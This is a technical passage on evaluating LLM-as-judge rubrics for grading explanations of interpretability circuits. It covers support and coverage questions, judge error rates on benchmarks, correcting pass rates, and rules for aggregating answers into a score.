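> This is an elegant circuit. The MLP layer marks every x. The attention head combines the marks from earlier positions, attending mostly to the latest x, and the model outputs the number of x's so far.

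The first sentence is left out because it is an opinion. The rest contains four claims, three of them in the last sentence. For each claim, the judge answers the question "Does the evidence support this claim, contradict it or leave it open?" The evidence consists of the correct outputs and the known role of each component. The three coverage questions are based on the same known roles, and their author would have written them before seeing the explanation.

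| Kind | Claim or question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | The MLP layer marks every x. | Supported | This is the layer's known role. |
| Support | The head combines the marks from earlier positions. | Supported | Averaging is a way of combining. |
| Support | The head attends mostly to the latest x. | Contradicted | It gives equal weight to every position so far. |
| Support | The model outputs the number of x's so far. | Contradicted | After x, a, x, c the output is 1/2, not 2. |
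| Coverage | Does the explanation state that the MLP layer marks whether each token is x? | Yes | The second sentence states it. |
| Coverage | Does it state that the head averages the marks over all positions so far? | No | It mentions neither averaging nor equal weight. |
| Coverage | Does it state that the output is the fraction of tokens so far that are x? | No | It describes a count. |

The evidence supports two of the four claims, and the explanation states one of the three known facts.

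"Combines" is true but vague, so it passes the support question. Only the coverage question about averaging reveals that the explanation omits how the head combines the marks. An explanation could also include the right detail but add a false one. If it stated that the head averages the marks over all positions and attends mostly to the latest x, it would pass the coverage question, and only a support question would expose the false addition.

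The mistake about counting produces two bad answers, because the explanation says something false and so also fails to state the truth. Whether the mistake should count twice depends on the aggregation rule.

The answers also depend on the evidence the judge has. If it had only the circuit's outputs, it would have to leave the first two claims undecided, because outputs alone do not show which component does the marking or the combining.

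### A rubric for explanations that leaves out truth

Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, built a rubric for explanations, though not for explanations of what a model computes. They collected about 26,000 explanations in which people and six language models justified their answers to multiple-choice questions on common sense, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading.

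The rubric has 13 yes-or-no questions. Two cover whether the text names the chosen answer and gives a reason, and it must do both to count as an explanation. Six are about the explanation's quality, including grammar, conciseness and coherence. The other five are about evidence and persuasive language, and whether they apply depends on the type of explanation. An explanation is good only if it meets every criterion for its type.

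GPT-4o judged explanations alongside two human experts. Its verdict followed from its answers to 13 questions, and its prompt never asked whether an explanation was good or bad. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed the prompt this way because earlier research had found that models can often recognize their own writing and tend to favor it. They report that the design worked, since GPT-4o rated its own explanations bad about as rarely as it did other models'.

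This is weak evidence that narrow questions reduce self-preference. They did not report an overall verdict from GPT-4o on the same explanations, so the result has no baseline. Few explanations by any writer were bad, so favoritism would have been hard to detect. Models may also differ in how good their explanations are, in which case equal rates could hide a bias.

The questions were also imprecise, even though their answers were yes or no. One question is whether an explanation is "culturally appropriate", and the judge has to decide what that means. The two experts' answers were similar overall on an agreement measure that gives partial credit, but one expert classed 406 of 920 explanations as justifications, the rubric's middle type, while the other classed only 229 that way. Command R+, an open model the researchers tested as a judge, put 894 in that class.

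The larger problem for interpretability is that the rubric doesn't test whether an explanation is accurate. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues prompt the judge to ignore whether the chosen answer was correct. They also considered a criterion of fidelity (how well an explanation reflects a system's internal decision process), but left it out as too specific to AI models for a general rubric. A fluent, concise and entirely false account of an attention head could therefore pass. An interpretability rubric can still compute the verdict from fixed answers, but its questions need to be about the explanation's claims.

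### Questions written by people and by models

Experts take a long time to write good questions. Each GIM problem took about 11 person-hours, though that includes inventing and reviewing the problem as well as writing its criteria (typically six). A researcher with hundreds of circuits to grade would want a language model to write the questions.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared criteria generated by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with those that physicians had written for 300 HealthBench conversations. When the model was given only the conversation, 56% of the criteria in each set had no close match in the other. Also giving it the physicians' criteria for 20 similar conversations reduced this to 41% of the physicians' criteria and 42% of the generated ones, but made the generated criteria more repetitive. The exact percentages mean little because they depend heavily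 on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. With a looser threshold, only 9% of the criteria generated without examples had no match.

It is more useful to compare the scores that the two sets of criteria produce. Dhole and Agichtein had a judge score the same responses with the generated criteria and with the physicians' criteria, and the rank correlation between the scores was 0.43 without examples and 0.55 with similar examples. Even 0.55 is too low for generated criteria to replace the physicians'.

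In one of the published examples, a woman in labor at a rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' criteria include specific advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first. The ten criteria generated without examples are more general, and five of them have the wrong sign. For instance, "Does not downplay the urgency of complications" carries −4 points, so a response loses points for taking the emergency seriously. The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the negative ones to −17, so a response that met all ten would score zero if the criteria were applied literally.

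Generated questions can make a judge less accurate than it is with no questions. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a collection of difficult problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The table shows how often the judges picked the better response in a pair.

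| Questions given to the judge | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Generated from the task alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Generated after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| Generated from samples, then split, filtered and reweighted | 73.3% | 64.8% |

When the questions were generated from the task alone, both judges did worse than chance. Adding sample responses when generating the questions helped GPT-4o a great deal, but only brought Llama back to about how well it had done without questions.

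The full method, in the last row, starts with eight sample responses. If more than two of them satisfy a question, the generator splits it into narrower ones. The method discards questions that overlap with others or that favor a weak model's output over a strong model's. It repeats this until it has rejected 15 proposals. By then, the average list has grown from about 7 questions to 20. It then adjusts the weights so that questions that tend to get the same answer do not dominate the total.

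Parts of this method are poorly suited to explanations of circuits. It is designed to rank responses, so it treats a question that most of them satisfy as too broad. When the aim is to check whether an explanation is correct, a question about the main component belongs on the list even if every explanation satisfies it. The filter based on strong and weak models is also doubtful here, since a stronger model may write a more convincing explanation of a circuit without understanding it any better.

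A researcher can keep the gain from sample responses by giving the generator practice explanations that will not be graded, then freezing the list of coverage questions before seeing the ones that will be. Before the list is frozen, someone who knows the circuit should still check each question against the evidence. A generated question might ask whether the explanation says the head *counts* the x's, which would fail every correct explanation. Others demand more detail than a correct explanation needs. Both studies used generators that were small or old by 2026 standards, so newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but neither study tested questions about what a network computes.

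## How the judge answers a question, and how often it is right

A judge can get even a clear question wrong. On checklist items for research reports and coding sessions, the best judges of early 2026 did about as well as trained annotators, but some cheaper models had nearly three times the best judge's error rate on the coding sessions. Part of the error depends on how a researcher sets up each call to the judge. The researcher can measure the remaining error by testing the judge against gold labels, and can partly correct for it.

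### One call to the judge

One coverage question about the running-fraction circuit is "Does the explanation state that the head averages the marks over all positions so far?" To answer it, the judge needs the explanation, the question and some instructions. It doesn't need the reference description of the circuit, because the question already contains the fact. For a support question, the judge also needs the evidence, such as activation patching results.

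In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models prompts of this kind. For a research report, the prompt contained the user's question, the whole report and one criterion. They told the judge to accept the same meaning in different words, so that it would not just look for keywords, and to answer "no" if the report only partly covered the criterion.

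The prompt should leave out the gold label, other judges' answers and the text's overall score, because the judge can simply follow them. It is also best to leave out the name of the system that wrote the explanation, in case the judge favors its own model family, although this does not hide the system's style.

The judge's prompt can include graded examples. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch added five to the prompt of a judge that was grading chemistry answers, and its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 of the judge's verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. *Autorubric* balances the examples between MET and UNMET so that the judge doesn't learn to favor either verdict.

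The judge's reply should follow a *schema*, a fixed list of fields with the values each may take. For the coding sessions, Peng and colleagues asked for the question's identifier, a short reason, and a result of either "success" or "fail". Allowing only these two results rules out replies such as "mostly yes", which someone would have to interpret. The identifier shows which question each answer belongs to when one reply covers several. The reason helps people find mistakes, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model may produce it after the fact, so it may not be why the judge chose the answer. For questions with more than two options, *Autorubric* shuffles their order, because judges can favor an option for its position.

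A judge does not always return its answers in the requested format. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 210 short science answers, and 30 of the replies did not contain ten readable verdicts. Software that enforces the format while the model writes can prevent most such failures, but it cannot prevent timeouts. Researchers therefore need to decide how to handle missing answers before they start. Zhu excluded them, while Peng and colleagues replaced them with random ones. Recording them as "no" would penalize an explanation for a technical fault.

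A judge should also be able to answer "cannot assess" when a question is ambiguous or part of the text is missing, since otherwise it has to guess. Finding that the evidence leaves a claim open is different, because that is a proper answer to a support question. *Autorubric* can skip questions the judge cannot assess, count them as zero, give them partial credit or treat them as failures. Skipping them can favor muddled explanations, just as discarding ambiguous sentences does.

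A program can answer some questions without a language model, such as whether the effect size in a report matches the one in the experiment's log. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) used language models to translate whole rubrics into Python code. The best programs matched human preferences more often than a small language-model judge did on three benchmarks, but on medical answers they picked the better response only 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Code is probably best used only for questions about exact values.

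### Locked rubrics and checked quotations

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a method that combines several of these restrictions. It addresses three problems: a judge may read the same rubric differently each time, cite evidence that isn't in the text, or be stricter or more lenient than human graders.

A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist, typically of 20 items, with a rule for what counts as evidence for each. A program then computes a *hash* of the checklist, a short code that would change if anyone edited it. Using the same checklist for every text in the task keeps the interpretation of the rubric fixed and the grading consistent. It doesn't show that the checklist is a good one, and the language model could produce a different one if run again.

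The judge receives the text as numbered sentences. For each item it answers 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence. In one student essay, the judge gave a 2 for stating a clear position and quoted from the essay's first sentence, keeping the student's misspelling of "definitely". A program checks that each quotation occurs word for word in the sentence the judge cited. For items about a whole paragraph, the judge must cite a longer passage, and for items about overall flow, it must write a short diagnosis with supporting quotations. When a quotation isn't enough to decide the score for an item, the judge lowers its confidence or flags the text for a person to review.

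This check catches invented quotations but not irrelevant ones. A judge could correctly quote "the head combines the marks" but wrongly take it to mean that the head averages them. A "no" to a coverage question is harder to document, because there is no passage to quote. Asking for the closest passage would at least show a reader what the judge considered.

The judge's answers to the items give a score for each trait, such as organization. If the judge answers a trait's five items with 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the text earns 6 of 10 possible points, which corresponds to 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. The last step uses 200 texts with human scores to fit a regression that predicts the overall score from the trait scores and a few other signals. It then matches the distribution of predictions to that of the human scores, so a text at the 70th percentile of the predictions gets the score at the 70th percentile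 of the human scores.

Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with four other methods on student essays, summaries and short generated texts. They measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. With GPT-4o on one set of essays, it reached 0.71, compared with 0.49 for the best alternative.

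That comparison favors RULERS, because the other methods had no human scores to calibrate with. When GPT-4o-mini gave each of those essays an overall score, calibration raised its agreement from 0.46 to 0.54. RULERS reached 0.71 with the same model, so calibration explains about a third of the gap on the essays. It explains more than half on the short generated texts. RULERS also used the length of each essay in its regression, while the recalibrated alternatives used only their own scores, so some of the remaining advantage may come from length.

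The benefit of quotations is less certain. Removing them lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05, and on the essays the drop was smaller than the standard error. The main reason to require quotations is that people can check them.

These figures all describe final scores, so they don't show how often the judge answered a single item correctly. Calibration can't correct a wrong answer about one attention head. It also requires human scores good enough to use as the standard, and few circuits have even one expert-graded explanation, let alone 200.

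### How often judges are right about a single question

Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench to measure directly how often a judge is right. Each of its 2,458 items has a text, one criterion and a human label for whether the text meets it. In 1,615 items, the text is a research report by an AI system, averaging about 7,100 tokens. In the other 843, it is a record of an AI coding agent's work, including failed attempts and repairs, and averages 49,400 tokens. An agent's record of its experiments on a circuit has a similar form to these coding records.

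Two groups of annotators labeled every item separately. They agreed on 90.4% of items, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers rechecked the rest.

The scores below are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of satisfied criteria that the judge passes and the percentage of unsatisfied criteria that it fails. Plain accuracy would be misleading because 698 of the 843 coding criteria were satisfied, so a judge that passed every criterion would have 83% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

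| Judge | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Average of the two annotator groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

Two of the small models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-OSS-20B, are within 10 points of the best judge on the reports but trail it by more than 17 points on the coding sessions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, does little better than guessing on the reports and is also the weakest on the coding sessions. The best models come close to the annotators on both. This comparison favors the annotators, because wherever the two groups agreed, their answer became the gold label.

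Balanced accuracy is 100% minus the average of the false-accept and false-reject rates, so GPT-5.4's 89.4% on coding sessions means that the two rates add up to about 21%.

Actual rubrics are probably harder to judge than those in RuVerBench, because Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of its criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three fast, lower-priced models on yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and medical conversations, and found plain accuracy of only 70% to 80%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the models were cheaper than most of the ones at the top of it and some of the human labels may be debatable.

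In RuVerBench, judges mostly erred by accepting partial evidence or by adding requirements. One criterion required all the information in a report to fall between 2019 and 2023, and Gemini passed the report because of its stated time frame, although some of the evidence was older. Another answer described the right software filters, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed it for not explicitly calling them a necessary measure. A judge grading an explanation of a circuit could similarly reject a correct description of a component's role because the explanation doesn't name the layer.

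The same model can be strict on one task and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 tended to invent requirements when grading coding sessions but to accept near-matches when grading research reports. Error rates measured on one kind of text are therefore a poor guide to error rates on another.

### Changing the instructions

Peng and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which required the criterion to be met explicitly and completely, and a more flexible one. They tested six models on a fifth of the benchmark. On coding sessions, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The flexible prompt lowered five of the six scores. On research reports, scores changed by at most 4 points.

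They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. But Kimi was the strongest of the six on coding sessions, and its loss was larger than one of the two big gains. The subset has only about 170 coding items, of which roughly 30 would be unsatisfied if it resembles the full set. These are spread over four equally weighted categories, so a few changed answers can move the score by several points. Testing the exact prompt with the exact judge is safer than assuming that strict wording helps.

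### One question at a time or the whole rubric

Grading ten questions in one call is cheaper than making ten calls, but the judge may overlook evidence for some questions, and its answer to one may affect its answers to the others.

In RuVerBench, judging several criteria in one call had small, mixed effects on accuracy for research reports but large effects for coding sessions. On the coding sessions, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two criteria per call. Every model lost accuracy with four or five, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five. GLM-5.1 had scored 80.8 on the full set of coding items, so that loss would leave it about as accurate as guessing. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to the difficulty of making several decisions over one long record. Unreadable replies may also have contributed, because they received random labels and one such reply can affect the answers to several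 criteria.

Rao and Callison-Burch used both methods on 5,003 questions about 1,021 shorter texts, including essays, chatbot replies and dialogues. Whole-rubric judging cut requests by 80% but cost by only 45% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 19% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the cost was for the models' output, and the models had to reason about every criterion with either method.

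Separate calls could be even cheaper if the criterion came after the text. Providers charge less for the opening of a prompt when it repeats the opening of an earlier prompt, but these prompts put the criterion before the text, so Luna's provider charged full price for the text almost every time.

A failed request also loses more answers when it covers a whole rubric. DeepSeek had nine failed requests with separate questions, which lost nine answers, and five with whole rubrics, which lost 24.

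The comparison was mainly meant to test *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Two such models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, read the whole rubric at once and cost from a sixteenth to less than a three-hundredth as much as the language-model judges. Each was significantly less accurate than the language-model judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. This held for both ways of running the language models, but it doesn't establish which of the two is more accurate. Decision models give no reason or quotation, so a researcher who used one to grade circuit explanations would have little to inspect when an answer looked wrong.

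Putting all the questions in one call may do little harm when the judge is grading a short explanation of a circuit. An agent's full record of its experiments is more like a coding session, so separate calls seem worth the extra cost there.

### Asking again and asking other models

A judge can give different answers to the same question, so researchers often ask several times and take the majority. If each answer is correct with probability *c*, independently of the others, the majority of three is correct with probability

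*c*³ + 3*c*²(1 − *c*)

If the judge answers a question correctly with probability *c*, the majority of three independent answers is correct with probability 3*c*² − 2*c*³. This is about 0.90 for *c* = 0.8 but 0.35 for *c* = 0.4, so voting raises accuracy on questions that the judge usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong.

On coding sessions, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.3 points and Kimi's by 3.0, and more votes added little. On research reports, no model gained much more than a point. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points on coding sessions with three votes, but with nine it scored 3.6 points below its single-vote score. Most of its nine answers were wrong on about 20% of the questions, so voting gave the wrong answer on those questions.

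Adding other models could correct such errors if the models fail on different questions. Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. But this is still more than chance would produce. If overlap means the errors two models share as a fraction of all errors either one makes, independent judges with these error rates would overlap by about 4% on the reports.

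Rao and Callison-Burch found much stronger evidence of shared errors. They examined the errors Jev was most confident about on criteria with several levels, such as essay grades. The language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The figure is probably lower for factual questions about a circuit, because this sample included only the most confident errors on fairly subjective scales. Even so, agreement among several models is not a substitute for gold labels.

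### Testing the judge against gold labels

To test a judge, a researcher needs explanations for which the correct answer to each question is known. With a compiled circuit, the researcher can write explanations that include or omit particular facts. Otherwise, experts have to supply the answers. Peng and colleagues' annotators had to look for evidence that an agent had completed an action, because a plan to act doesn't show that the agent did so. The same rule would suit reports on interpretability experiments.

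The test set should include many plausible cases where the right answer is "no". Zhu learned this from an early set of science answers, on which models from the judge's family made almost no errors. In the harder version, each question had a checklist of ten facts, and each answer contained a random selection of them. A missing fact was often replaced by a similar but different statement. For example, one answer about refrigerators contained the statement that evaporation releases heat into the interior, instead of the fact that absorbing heat makes the refrigerant evaporate.

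The judge then answers every question with the same prompt, model and settings as in the real grading. For each question, the researcher computes

- the false-accept rate, which is the share of cases with a gold "no" where the judge said "yes"
- the false-reject rate, which is the share of cases with a gold "yes" where the judge said "no".

Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 4.72% of the 1,800 readable verdicts. It accepted 10.4% of the absent facts but rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. In the refrigerator answer, it correctly rejected the false statement about evaporation but accepted a fact about an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. For someone using the judge to find omissions, the 10.4% rate matters much more than the overall error rate.

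The errors were also concentrated in a few checklist lines, with five of the 130 accounting for 25 of the 85 errors. Each line had about 14 answers, so the judge was wrong roughly a third of the time on those five lines and 3.5% of the time on the rest. Rewriting those five lines could therefore remove many of the errors.

With so few cases per line, the rates are rough, and some lines may look bad by chance. Even if a judge makes no false accepts on 30 wrong items, its true false-accept rate could be as high as about 10%. Answers to the same question also tend to share errors, so Zhu calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. The 95% interval for the false-accept rate was 5.5% to 15.5%.

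These error rates would probably be higher for realistic explanations, because Zhu's answers repeated the checklist facts word for word. The test covered only one model, and the figures leave out the 30 unreadable replies. If all of those counted as errors, the overall error rate would be 18.3%.

### Why internal consistency is not accuracy

Gold labels are expensive, so it is tempting to use a statistic that needs none. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, comes from educational testing and measures how strongly the items on a test rise and fall together. For *K* yes-or-no questions,

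KR-20 = (*K* / (*K* − 1)) × (1 − Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) / *s*²)

where *p*ⱼ is the share of texts that pass question *j* and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when texts that pass one question tend to pass the others.

The KR-20 formula doesn't use the correct answers. A judge that says "yes" to every question about a long explanation and "no" to every question about a short one would get a KR-20 of 1, the maximum, without checking any claims.

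Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.5223 from the judge's answers and 0.5231 from the gold labels, which contain no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the texts differed in quality. A low value may therefore mean that the explanations are about equally good, and a high value may mean that the judge repeats its mistakes.

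### Correcting a pass rate

Known error rates make it possible to estimate how many texts really meet a criterion. Let *p* be the true pass rate, *a* the false-accept rate and *r* the false-reject rate. Of the texts that should pass, the judge passes a share 1 − *r*. Of those that should fail, it passes a share *a*. The observed pass rate *q* is therefore

*q* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Collecting the terms with *p* gives *q* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *r*), so

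*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If a judge with Zhu's error rates marks 60% of explanations as stating what an attention head does, the true share is *p* = (0.60 − 0.104) / (1 − 0.104 − 0.001), or about 55%. The correction is larger when fewer explanations pass. If the judge passed 20%, the true share would be about 11%, because nearly half of the passes would be false.

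Uncertainty in the error rates makes the corrected result uncertain too. Using the ends of Zhu's interval for *a*, an observed 60% could correct to anything from 53% to 58%, before allowing for chance in the 60% itself. If *a* + *r* is close to 1, the judge is hardly better than guessing, and the small denominator magnifies every error in *q*. The formula can also give an impossible answer. With Zhu's rates, an observed 10% gives a slightly negative *p*, so either the sample was unrepresentative by chance or the error rates don't apply.

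The most serious problem for comparing two systems is that the judge may make errors at different rates on each. If the rates are the same, the errors shrink the difference between the systems but keep their order. The rates could differ if one system writes more convincing false explanations. Suppose that both systems are right half the time, and that the judge falsely accepts 5.5% of the first system's wrong explanations and 15.5% of the second's. The observed pass rates would be about 53% and 58%. Correcting both pass rates with the average false-acceptance rate of 10.4% would increase the false difference from 5 points to 5.6.

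The same problem arises when the test set is easier than the real explanations, or when *q* and the error rates describe different kinds of verdict. For example, error rates for single questions cannot be used to correct the share of explanations that pass a whole checklist.

A researcher can have an expert check random samples of each system's passes and failures instead of relying on error rates measured on other explanations. If the judge passes 60% of a system's explanations, and the expert finds that 90% of the passes and 5% of the failures were correct, the estimated share of correct explanations is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 56%. This takes expert time for every system, but it measures the judge's accuracy on the explanations it graded.

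## From answers to a score

The rule that turns a judge's answers into a score can matter more than the choice of judge model. Asgari and colleagues showed this with a set of generated questions about their security reports. With the same answers, 5.6% of the correct reports passed when a report had to pass every question, and 69.4% passed when it could fail one.

### Aggregation rules

The simplest rule is the share of questions passed. If *g*ⱼ is 1 when a text passes question *j* and 0 when it fails, and there are *K* questions, then

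score = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ) / *K*

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used this ratio, which comes from the earlier benchmark InfoBench, to score chatbots on conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. It pooled the questions from all conversations, so a conversation with 20 questions counted twice as much as one with 10. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, instead scores each task separately, then averages the scores. Averaging by task seems better for comparing interpretability agents, because pooling would let a circuit with 64 attention heads outweigh several circuits with eight heads each.

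*LifeSearch* also gives each question a weight *w*ⱼ, so the score is Σ *w*ⱼ*g*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ. Some rubrics add penalties for things a text should not contain, and then only the positive weights go in the denominator, as in HealthBench. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives an example where the judge answers on a scale from 0 to 4. Two criteria with weights 10 and 5 get answers of 4 and 2, which earns 10 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 50 of 60 possible points. A penalty of 30 reduces this to 20, so the score is 100 × 20/60, or 33.3.

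A researcher can also report two numbers. *Precision* is the share of the explanation's claims that the evidence supports, and *coverage* is the share of the known facts that the explanation states.

The all-must-pass rule multiplies the answers, *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₖ, so a single 0 fails the text. A more lenient version passes any text with at most one failed question.

The invented explanation of the running-fraction circuit made four claims, two of them supported, and stated one of the three known facts. The table shows its score under each rule.

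| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions passed | (2 + 1) / (4 + 3) | 43% |
| Weighted sum: 4 points per fact stated, −1 per contradicted claim | (4 − 2) / 12 | 17% |
| Precision and coverage kept apart | 2/4 and 1/3 | 50% and 33% |
| All-must-pass | 4 failed questions | Fail |
| At most one failure | 4 failed questions | Fail |

The weights in the second row are made up, and they largely determine the result. With a penalty of 3 points per contradicted claim, the same explanation would score −17%.

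A single percentage also doesn't show what went wrong. An explanation that made four claims, three of them true but unimportant, and included none of the known facts would also score 43%. Its precision would be 75% and its coverage zero, so the two are usually worth reporting separately.

The mistake about counting makes the explanation fail two questions. Under the lenient rule, an otherwise correct explanation that described the output as a count would therefore fail, while one that left out the output altogether would have only one failure and pass. A researcher might want to treat false statements more harshly than omissions, but it would be better to do so explicitly, for example by allowing one failed coverage question and no contradicted claims.

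The rule also has to specify how to count claims that the evidence does not settle. If they count as failures under all-must-pass, a single untested claim fails the whole explanation. If the rule ignores them, a judge can avoid difficult decisions by marking claims "unsure". *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) warns that a judge with an "unsure" option may choose it for every statement, which leaves nothing to score, or may answer only "yes" and "unsure", which inflates the score.

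The same paper proposes a rule with adjustable strictness, the generalized power mean:

score = ((*g*₁ᵖ + *g*₂ᵖ + … + *g*ₖᵖ) / *K*)^(1/*p*)

For yes-or-no answers, this is the share of questions passed when *p* is 1. For smaller positive values of *p*, it is that share raised to the power 1/*p*, so with *p* = 1/2 the 43% in the table becomes 18%. As *p* approaches zero, the score of any text that fails a question approaches zero, which is the score it would get under all-must-pass.

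Changing the weights seems to matter much less than changing how many failures the rule allows. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the questions and answers fixed and compared several ways of averaging the answers, including the reweighting method of Shen and colleagues. None gave a consistent improvement. This is compatible with the large effect in the security experiment, because new weights typically move an average only slightly, while under all-must-pass one answer can decide the verdict. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects that an equally weighted average counts an answer the judge was unsure of as much as a confident one. This problem is worse under all-must-pass, where one uncertain answer can fail the whole text.

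### How strictness compounds

If question *j* wrongly fails a share *e*ⱼ of correct texts, and these errors are independent, the share of correct texts that pass under all-must-pass is

(1 − *e*₁) × (1 − *e*₂) × … × (1 − *e*ₖ)

If a text must pass all ten questions, and each question wrongly fails 5% of correct texts, only about 60% of correct texts (0.95¹⁰) will pass. Allowing one failure would raise this to about 91%. These figures assume that errors on different questions are independent, which is unlikely to be fully true, but across 12 versions of the security rubric, Asgari and colleagues found that multiplying the questions' pass rates predicted the actual rate to within 2 percentage points.

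The allowance also lets flawed texts pass if they fail only one question. In the environment with the exposed payroll files, five flawed reports failed at least one of the hand-written questions. Four of them failed exactly one, so they would have passed under the allowance.

The content of the questions mattered even more than the rule. The six hand-written questions per environment passed 96% to 98% of the correct reports, while sets of eight or twelve questions that Claude Opus 5.5 generated from the same inventories passed 2% to 8%. The hand-written questions and the set of twelve generated ones both caught every planted flaw. Switching among the three Claude judges changed the share of correct reports passed by less than 5 points for either rubric.

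Correct reports failed the generated questions mainly because the questions required content that the task did not. One question was whether the report recommended turning off public access to the payroll files, but a report only had to identify the problem. A generated rubric for the running-fraction circuit could similarly require the size of the activation patching effect, even though an explanation of the circuit can be correct without it.

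Adding questions to a rubric does not always make more correct texts fail. Going from two hand-written questions to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52.1% to 100%, while the share of correct reports passed stayed at 95.8%. Under all-must-pass, an added question lowers the share of correct texts that pass only if some correct text fails it.

### Why accuracy can hide a useless rubric

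An ordinary accuracy figure might not reveal that a rubric fails nearly everything. If a share *d* of the texts in a test set are flawed, then

accuracy = *d* × (share of flawed texts caught) + (1 − *d*) × (share of correct texts passed)

The generated questions at the start of this section, which averaged 7.7 per environment, caught 98.6% of flawed reports and passed 5.6% of correct ones. Their accuracy is therefore 89% on a set where 90% of the reports are flawed, but 52%, barely above chance, on a balanced set.

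The hand-written rubric passed 97.2% of the correct reports in the same set and caught 83.3% of the flawed ones. On the set with 90% flawed reports, its accuracy would be about 85%, so the nearly useless rubric would rank above it. Researchers often build test sets by planting mistakes, which produces several flawed texts for each correct one, so they should report both rates or balanced accuracy.

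### Evidence against fixed questions

Fixed questions can be worse than an overall verdict. Asgari and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and news summaries that language models wrote from supplied sources. People had checked each one for unsupported statements. The researchers sampled 160 responses, half of them faithful to the source. Claude Opus wrote ten general questions about faithfulness, ranked by importance, and Claude Sonnet applied them to every response. A response passed only if it passed every question.

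| Grading method | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Top 3 questions | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Top 6 questions | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| All 10 questions | 41.2% | 95.0% |

With ten questions instead of a free-form verdict, the judge caught 7 percentage points more of the unfaithful responses but passed 39 points fewer of the faithful ones. Balanced accuracy fell from about 84% to 68%. With only three questions, it was 85%, about the same as with the free-form verdict.

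More than half of the 40 faithful question-answering responses failed one rubric question, which ruled out inferences beyond what the source directly supports. In one case, the passages said that Oracle's founder had stepped down as chief executive and that two people would replace him. The response concluded that Oracle had two chief executives because he had stepped down. The human annotators accepted this, but the response failed two of the ten rubric questions. Explanations of circuits also depend on inferences, since researchers conclude what a head does from several measurements.

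When Sonnet read the same ten questions as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses. The wording was the same, so most of the strictness came from the rule that a response fails if it fails any one question.

The effect was smaller on SummEdits, a collection of conversation summaries that people labeled as consistent or inconsistent with the conversation. A ten-question checklist lowered the share of consistent summaries that passed from 91.1% to 76.7% and raised the share of inconsistent ones that were caught from 76.0% to 83.6%. None of the three checklist lengths had a higher balanced accuracy than the free-form verdict.

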